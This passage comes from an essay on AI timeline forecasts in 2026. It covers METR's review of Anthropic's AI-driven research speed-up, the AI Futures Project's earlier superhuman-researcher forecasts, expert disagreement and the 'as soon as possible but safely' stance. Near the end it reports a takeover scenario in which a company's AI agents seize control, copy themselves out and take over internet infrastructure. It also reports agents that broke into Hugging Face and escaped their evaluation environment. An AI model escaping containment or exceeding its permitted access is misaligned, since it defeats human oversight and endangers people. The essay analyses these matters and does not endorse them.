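Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version would not have settled the matter.

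Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its review of Anthropic's risk report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious. It calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

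### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish their own figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude models also produced the ratings used for this estimate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to release a system.

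OpenAI's November figures show that the intern's work is uneven. Without human help, its agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, so the intern evidently still fails at most tasks of this length, even though it can do some that last days. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

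It is harder to tell how much all this speeds up the researchers. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees picked an emoji to show how much faster the newest model made them, and the reported speed-up reached 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt had raised doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

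OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's question measured the gain over an older model that was already useful.

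METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures AI's speed-up by experiment instead of relying on people's impressions. In the pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but the pilot tested only one well-defined task.

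### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the researchers' speed

Cotra explains how researchers could work 12 times as fast while AI progress only doubles in speed. AI improves through more computing power for training and through better software, meaning better algorithms and designs. AI researchers speed up only the software. If each used to contribute half of all progress, and the contribution from computing power doesn't change, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast, since 0.5 + (0.5 × 3) = 2.

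Better software takes both labor and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and computing power for experiments. Tripling software progress with no extra computing power therefore requires nine times the labor. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times the labor, but she raises her estimate to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

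The weak point is the assumption that computing power for experiments did not grow faster than usual. Anthropic would have good reason to give its faster researchers more of it, and METR ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for *training*. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times the labor, but only about 4.2 times if computing power for experiments also grew to twice its usual trend. Tadepalli estimates that, allowing realistically for such growth, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

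### The AI Futures Project's update

On November 10, five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of Anthropic's progress by 1.7. METR's figure was 1.9, and adding 80 percent of the 0.9 increase to 1 gives about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's plausible range and 2.6 at the high end.

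The estimate surprised them because in August even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They tried several ways of working out what the estimate meant for when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it extrapolates or simulates | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
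| Labor uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extra research speed-up from each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

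*Research taste* is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The first method extends the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line until AI qualifies as a SAR. It assumes that automation won't speed up progress any further, but it still gives a date in 2027 because progress is already much faster than it was historically. Only one of the two dates in the table allows for uncertainty about the model's settings.

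The labor-uplift method extends the staff's reported speed-ups along an exponential curve and gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think the curve may rise too slowly, which would make the date too late, but also that the staff may overstate their speed-ups, which would make it too early.

The third method starts from Anthropic's graph of how much of its research its models do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who made a similar extrapolation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of the year. The share can't keep growing at its recent rate until it reaches 100 percent, though. Companies presumably automate the easiest tasks first, so automating the last tenth of the research could take longer than automating the rest.

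The fourth method looks at how much each additional ECI point speeds up research, an effect that must have been growing recently. If it keeps growing in a straight line, and the staff's reports are taken at face value, a SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI instead gave no meaningful help a year ago, so that the entire speed-up is recent, the date moves up to July.

Tom Davidson's toy model describes a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. If that happens, the model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it doesn't establish whether it will happen. Lifland and colleagues infer that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would come sometime in 2027.

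The last method runs the group's full model many times with different settings and keeps only the simulated futures in which AI was multiplying progress by 1.7 in November 2026. In the median remaining future, a SAR arrives in February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line method's date because the remaining futures usually start with better research taste and automation continues to speed them up. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moves the date later, because it implies that AI's contribution grew more slowly than in most of those futures.

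Filtering this way treats a rough guess as an observation. Someone who had trusted the old model would have concluded partly that the model was wrong and partly that the true speed-up was probably below 1.7. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They describe the analysis as highly preliminary.

The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or what Anthropic's staff say, so an error in one source could shift several dates together. All of this also describes one company, while the figure for all developers was 1.4.

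After weighing the methods, all the group's forecasters expected a SAR in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development much, and both are far earlier than the expert panel's late-2050s median for AGI.

### How the dates have moved since April 2025

After *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the group moved its forecasts later, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030. In 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier again.

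*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take longer still if computing power and staff numbers grew more slowly, before allowing for any help from AI.

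Every revision since then has moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from mid-2032 to January 2030 over the same period. In November both expected a SAR, a more difficult milestone, by the end of 2027. For Lifland, that was at least two years before the date he had given for the Automated Coder less than three months earlier.

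The group estimates that AI's contribution to the speed of research is now five months ahead of the scenario. Measured progress as a whole was behind the scenario in July, but the two comparisons use different measures, so both can be right.

### The feedback loop

The earliest predicted dates for superintelligence depend on a loop in which AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments take computing time no matter how quickly someone thinks of them. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than these obstacles slow it down.

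That balance greatly affects when superintelligence would arrive. Suppose superintelligence is ten steps away, each step would have taken a year at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast. The first step then takes six months. If the loop makes each step 10 percent faster than the last, the second takes five and a half months and the tenth takes two and a half. If the obstacles outweigh the loop and each step is 10 percent slower than the last, the second takes nearly seven months and the tenth takes more than fifteen.

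| Speed of each step compared with the last | Time for ten steps | Arrival, counting from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent slower | 8.4 years | Spring 2035 |
| The same | 5 years | End of 2031 |
| 10 percent faster | 3.4 years | Spring 2030 |

The first and last rows are five years apart, though both start from the same measured speed. No one could distinguish them by surveying today's progress, because after one year both would still look much like the middle row.

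Recent estimates suggest a stronger loop than any of these. If AI was multiplying progress by 1.2 in May and by 1.7 in November, the multiplier rose by about 40 percent in half a year. Anthropic covered a little less than one step in that time, so the rise was roughly 50 percent per step. If that rate continued, all ten steps would take about a year and a half. But both estimates are rough, and two points six months apart can't show how long such growth will last. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

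The feedback loop matters much less for near milestones. If a SAR is two steps away, it takes about eleven and a half months in the fastest row and twelve and a half in the slowest. That is why the straight-line method can put a SAR in 2027 without any feedback. A 2027 date for a SAR depends mainly on how far away it is and on whether METR has the current speed right.

There is little to measure yet for the steps after that. The benchmarks consist mostly of software and research tasks with clear answers, and the company data cover only AI research. Neither shows whether a shortage of data from other fields would slow the later steps.

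## Why informed estimates still differ by decades

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century, or by the late 2050s without that assumption. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a SAR in 2027. Both groups follow AI closely, but their dates are about thirty years apart.

### How much definitions and dates explain

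The two groups forecast different milestones. A SAR only has to excel at AI research, a much narrower test than LEAP's. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which sets a higher intellectual standard than LEAP's AGI, will arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts give AGI only a 20 percent chance by 2039. Matching the milestones therefore closes the gap by perhaps a year. LEAP's other conditions, that the system must be on sale and that most of the panel must agree it is AGI, may account for several more years. The AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows development may also account for several.

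The groups also answered about six months apart. In August, Kokotajlo, the team's most aggressive forecaster, still gave a SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029, so he would have named a date a year or two later if he had answered alongside the panel. The panelists might also answer differently now, because they replied before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, and before METR reported on Anthropic.

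Differences in definitions, conditions and dates together probably explain at most ten years of the gap. The rest is real disagreement, which persists when everyone answers the same question. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organization, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less.

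### Three disagreements of substance

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining differences to three questions. One is whether today's methods can reach AGI if developers keep adding computing power and data. Those who think so point out that models have improved with scale in a regular way over several powers of ten. Doubters reply that models still fail on unfamiliar kinds of problems, and that developers may run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and can't plan. But someone can doubt today's methods and still think human-level AI could arrive before 2050. LeCun said in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", or possibly much longer.

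People also disagree about how fast AI will spread through the economy. In one experiment, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up by 20 percent. Both studies used models that are now far out of date. The speed of adoption hardly affects when AGI first exists, so this disagreement explains little of the gap between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts.

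The last question is how abruptly AI will improve once it can do AI research. On the gradual view, AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then a lot, and people see each stage coming. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined this view as the expectation that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one. On the rapid view, AI companies could make years of progress in months, largely out of public sight. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to put a decade or more between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

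Sarma and colleagues group the answers into four typical positions:

| Position | Date it implies |
|---|---|
| Scaling today's methods is enough, and AI speeds up AI research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Scaling helps, but AGI needs some new ideas | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
| Today's methods will hit fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Capability may come soon but will spread slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

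In early 2026, they called the question of whether today's methods can lead to AGI arguably the central one. Whether AI can improve itself now looks more important. If AGI needs new methods, automated researchers could look for them, so a strong enough feedback loop would make the limits of today's methods much less of an obstacle. Doubters can answer that today's systems also can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent those methods, in which case the loop would stall early.

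### The case for long timelines

Today's better-informed sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly. They deny that this will soon add up to AGI.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the argument in September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much research its models lead. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize, and they would become the bottleneck. He cites programming as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need programmers and ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

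Suppose the in-between work takes up 30 percent of a research project's time. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. That bottleneck rules out a runaway explosion, but it still allows more than three years of progress in one. The argument supports a date in the 2050s only if the human share is large or, as Narayanan believes, limits outside the laboratory matter more.

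Naam relies on data about real work. By September, benchmark scores implied that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success. OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI implied about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9. The messiness of real work may explain only part of the gap. Staff may also have given the AI some tasks that nobody could do, and Anthropic, which has published less detail, may be ahead of both companies. Still, it is hard to imagine a model running a laboratory if it fails a fifth of 12-minute tasks.

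Sceptics also doubt that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else. Tadepalli notes that METR's report has no evidence on whether it would.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the fullest reply in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord say that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks the missing ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want a method that works, and an AI can find one by patiently combining known ideas. An AI researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

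In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that it is "totally wrong" to think a model like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities, but he expects automated researchers to fix this. Kokotajlo agrees and predicts that weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do will "melt away" once progress accelerates.

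The reply is strong for a SAR and weaker for the steps after it. Even for a SAR, the comparison with mathematics is imperfect, since a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing an idea about training may take weeks on expensive chips. For the later steps, Patel and Kokotajlo predict what automated researchers will manage to do, but no such researchers exist yet to observe.

### Reactions to METR's report

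In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Everyone learned this on the same day, but readers couldn't see most of METR's key evidence, so their conclusions could depend heavily on what they already believed.

Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In the scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarizes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a company's own AI agents take control of the company, copy themselves outside it and take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet. Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain, but this scenario leaves no time for the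 four-year doubling of the economy in his 2018 account.

Patel's forecast also changed considerably. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

In his post on the new forecasts, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He is also impatient with people who needed METR to persuade them, since the companies had been describing much the same pace for months.

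In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. An explosion would require the feedback loop between AI and AI research to keep speeding up progress. He is much more confident than before that better models supply a lot more research labor. He also thinks the recent speed-up rules out the strictest views about computing shortages, which some economists hold. But a shortage could still appear later, so he considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

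Others were not persuaded that superintelligence is near. Naam had argued against runaway self-improvement in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Two weeks after METR's report, he told the forecasters that they were the ones who needed to update, and called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then backed away from them. He calculates that if AI really made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company would rather fire 98 percent of them than give up its best models, and he doubts they would agree. He also notes that Google DeepMind's newest public models have largely caught up, which is hard to explain if the leaders' internal AI gives them a decisive advantage.

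Davidson argues that if AI labor didn't cause the speed-up, improvements must have become easier to make, which also favors an explosion. That doesn't fully answer Tadepalli, who thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If the speed-up came from extra chips, it isn't evidence that AI progress can keep accelerating without them.

In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will rapidly improve its own software, without extra chips, within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, calls this the main difference between them. So disagreement about one probability can account for most of the gap between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2040.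 Both men agree that even a 20 percent chance calls for a serious plan.

### Who has forecast well so far

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, since it hasn't arrived. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of AI timelines and found that expert predictions looked no different from non-expert ones. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction. LEAP's estimate of 2050 fits that pattern, although respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey placed AGI 45 years ahead.

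We can learn more from forecasts of nearer events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, AI systems reached a gold-medal score. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. A single miss could be bad luck, but Todd (2026) found the same kind of error across eighteen months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. His own forecasts were also too slow, though he was more optimistic about AI than most.

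| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd, 2025: 97 percent in 2030 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, 2025: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Solving a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

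Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Some prominent sceptics also underestimated it. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an attack on forecasts of AGI before 2030, now carries the added note "It looks like I was wrong!"

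Company heads have erred in the other direction. In March 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. A year later, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. The software industry as a whole did not come close. Todd finds that such leaders were only a little too optimistic overall, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. Anthropic made a bigger prediction in 2025, when it told the US government to expect "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research proposes to count that prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do what the prediction implies, such as automating virtually all AI research.

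The biggest surprises, however, came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment or economic output by now were right. The record is therefore a good reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner than most experts think, but a much weaker reason to expect it to do everyone's job sooner.

### Selection, incentives and forecasts that change the outcome

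The selection effect among Metaculus users extends to the whole field. People who think AGI is distant usually work on something else and never publish a date, so full-time AGI forecasters would lean toward early dates even if the evidence didn't support them. Superforecasters probably lean the other way, because they built their reputations mostly on questions about world politics, where predictions of dramatic change within a few months are usually wrong. Sarma and colleagues know of no evidence on whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of discussion.

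The forecasters also influence one another. Patel wrote parts of his essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her analysis of METR's report. So four people who name early dates may provide much less than four independent opinions.

Commercial interests also make the evidence harder to interpret. The largest technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, whereas the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom cost about $500 million over a decade. Today's spending is evidence that the companies believe their own forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, since a company may spend simply because it fears a rival will get there first. Commercial interests can also affect the measurements. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems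 and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score. That is a reason to discount early FrontierMath results, but it doesn't explain how AI solved problems whose answers nobody knew.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a target that the semiconductor industry planned around, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring the date forward, but they may also alarm governments or companies into slowing down. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 holds only if nobody slows down. If its warnings lead to a slowdown and no SAR arrives that year, nobody could tell whether the forecast was wrong.

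### How much weight each group deserves

Different groups deserve the most weight on different questions. The best guides to how soon AI will automate AI research are the people who study it closely, including the AI Futures Project and the company heads, though the heads' predicted dates should be moved later. Even these forecasts need some caution, since the recent speed-up surprised the AI Futures Project. The economists and superforecasters on and around LEAP have underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but they deserve more trust on how fast businesses and institutions change. Sceptics such as Naam and Tadepalli are most useful on the steps between automated AI research and superintelligence, where there is almost no data.

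These views can be combined by averaging the chance each gives that AI will be better than any human expert by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent, taken here as 55, and Erdil at about 20. LEAP has published no figure for that year, but 5 percent would fit its experts' 20 percent by 2039. With equal weights, the average is 27 percent. Giving any one of them half the weight and splitting the rest equally keeps the average between 21 and 34 percent.

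The combined figure falls below 10 percent only if LEAP's experts get about 85 percent of the weight, and it rises above 50 percent only if Kokotajlo gets almost 90 percent. That much trust in either seems hard to justify, because LEAP's experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress for years, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved nearly three years later and back again within about eighteen months.

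## What "as soon as possible but safely" means

People who agree on when superintelligence could arrive may still disagree on when it should. One common answer is "as soon as possible, but safely". The phrase covers a range of positions, and two people who both accept it can want opposite things once a system exists.

Suppose a company has built a superintelligent system and estimates a 5 percent chance that launching it would kill everyone. Another year of safety work would cut that to 3 percent. "As soon as possible" favors launching now and "safely" favors waiting, so the company can't use the phrase to decide without knowing how to weigh speed against safety.

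### Three readings

On the *safety-first* reading, the developer must make superintelligence safe before launching it, however long that takes, so it needs a limit on acceptable risk. With a limit of 5 percent, it can launch today, and with a limit of 3 percent, it can launch in a year. With a limit of 1 percent, the wait depends on how fast further safety work reduces the risk. If every year removes 40 percent of the remaining risk, as the first one does, the risk falls to 1.8 percent after two years and reaches 1 percent a little after three. A limit of 0.1 percent would take more than seven years. If safety work stopped reducing the risk at 2 percent, a developer with a 1 percent limit would never launch, even if it never decided against building superintelligence.

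On the *trade-off* reading, the developer accepts some risk to avoid some delay. Suppose it thinks waiting another year is worthwhile only if that cuts the risk by at least one percentage point. The first year of work cuts the risk by 2 points, the second by 1.2 and the third by about 0.7, so the developer waits two years and launches with a 1.8 percent risk. A developer that required a cut of at least 3 points per year would launch at once.

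Counting deaths gives a rough justification for such an exchange rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the number of people who die each day at 170,000. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them all, waiting a year would lose as many lives, on average, as adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk of killing everyone. This count overstates the lives lost by waiting, since no technology would stop every death from its first day, and it leaves out people who have not been born yet.

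On the *parallel* reading, safety researchers work alongside the engineers but have no say over the launch date. The company launches now, at 5 percent, and the safety team continues its work afterwards if it can. Defenders can point out that engineers have made most technologies safer by using them and fixing the faults they found, so a year of real use may teach more than a year in the laboratory. That is a good argument for releasing a chatbot, but it fails for a launch that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to fix the fault.

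| Reading | Developer's rule | Launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-first | Risk must be 1% or less | In a little over three years | 1% |
| Trade-off | Wait a year if it cuts the risk by a point or more | In two years | 1.8% |
| Parallel | Launch when the system works | Now | 5% |

President Donald Trump comes close to the parallel reading. In September 2026 he rejected calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "we can put guardrails" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The guardrails are added to the race and don't limit its speed.

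### The premises

The stance assumes that superintelligence would bring very large benefits and that delaying it would do real harm, since otherwise there would be no reason to hurry. It also assumes that safety work can reduce the risk, which is the only reason to wait, and that someone can tell when the risk is low enough.

Bostrom's list of benefits includes cures for all diseases, therapies that would restore old people to youthful health, and help avoiding wars and countering new bioweapons. The argument also requires that these benefits depend on superintelligence. If AI as capable as the top human experts could deliver most of the cures within a couple of decades, there would be much less reason to hurry beyond that level.

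Some people may also benefit more than others. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a large majority of the researchers surveyed expected this inequality and worried about it. The total benefits can still be enormous, but launching would expose everyone to the risk, including the people who gain least.

Bostrom discusses the risks of delay in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He writes that one could equally argue that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since disease and old age will otherwise kill everyone now alive. Other writers have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous heart operation, because a patient who refuses surgery is still ill and faces a small daily risk of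 dying that adds up, while a roulette player can avoid the danger by putting the gun down.

The comparison with heart surgery answers anyone who assumes waiting does no harm, but it is less convincing as a guide to who should decide. A heart patient consents to the operation, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, many of them young and healthy, and most of whom had never been asked. Also, a patient who refuses the operation dies, but humanity would survive a delay even though people would die during it.

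It is easy to accept that work reduces risk, but hard to quantify by how much. In the example, a year of work removed two-fifths of the risk. If it had removed none, people would have died during the wait without the launch becoming any safer, and the company would have had to choose between launching now and never launching. The timing of the work may also matter a lot. If researchers can learn most of what they need only by studying a very capable system, slowing down before such a system exists does little to improve safety.

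The last premise is the weakest. The example assumed the company's figures of 5 and 3 percent, but nobody knows how to produce such figures for a real system. Regulators can estimate the risk of an aircraft or a drug by counting failures. Telling a 5 percent risk from a 3 percent one that way would take several hundred launches, and the counting couldn't continue after the first catastrophe.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) argues that "we do not even have clear frameworks" for thinking about where self-improving AI will lead. Experts don't agree on a test for safety either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests asking American and Chinese experts what they think the risks are and which methods for addressing each are most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but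 expects views to converge as the risks become more apparent.

How this ignorance affects a developer depends on which reading it follows. A safety-first developer doesn't launch, because it can't confirm that it has met its condition. A trade-off developer has to act on a guess, and will launch too early if the guess is optimistic. A developer that follows the parallel reading carries on as before, because the figure never affected its decision.

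### What supporters say

Safe Superintelligence, the company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, has the stated aim closest to this phrase. Its founders said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. This puts safety first, because a developer whose safety work fell behind would have to slow down, though how strict the requirement is depends on the method of measuring whether safety is ahead.

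Sutskever has since supported *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories believe AI could help create a dramatically better future but the world may need "the option to buy time", so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down. Sutskever commented that this will work only if countries do it together and well, because "a bad implementation can make things worse".

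OpenAI's Sam Altman had been a leading advocate of speed. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI paused its model training. Altman then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

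Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in an essay that September. According to the Chinese-language article *AI面临失控？*, by 杨, he hoped that companies would make a practice of voluntarily slowing down until they had common safety standards. This condition puts safety first in research as well as at launch. The article also notes that it fits oddly with OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher.

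The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favor slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Anthropic has also said that frontier companies, including itself, should be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

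Nobody making these remarks says what level of risk they would launch at, or how much delay they would accept to reduce it, so most of the remarks fit both the safety-first and the trade-off readings. They also include a condition about rivals, so a company could sincerely prefer a slower pace and still never slow down.

Bostrom is more definite. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should often move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. On this view, "as soon as possible" applies to building the system and "safely" to releasing it. He supports this position with a model of the trade-off between deaths during the wait and the risk of the launch. Like Sutskever, he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

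The slogan assumes that a ship in harbor is fairly safe. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated, and had escaped "their intended environment", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If a much more capable system could do something similar, part of the launch risk would begin when the company built it, and pausing before deployment would be too late to avoid that part. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch and assumes one to keep the model simple.

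### How the stance differs from its rivals

An unconditional accelerationist would launch the system at 5 percent and see no reason to plan the extra year of safety work. Few people defend speed at any risk; the more common argument is that slowing down is impossible or would itself be dangerous. The US Treasury's version, as Axios quotes it, is "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That argument would justify launching at 5 percent, and also at 20, unless its supporters say at what point the system becomes more dangerous than China.

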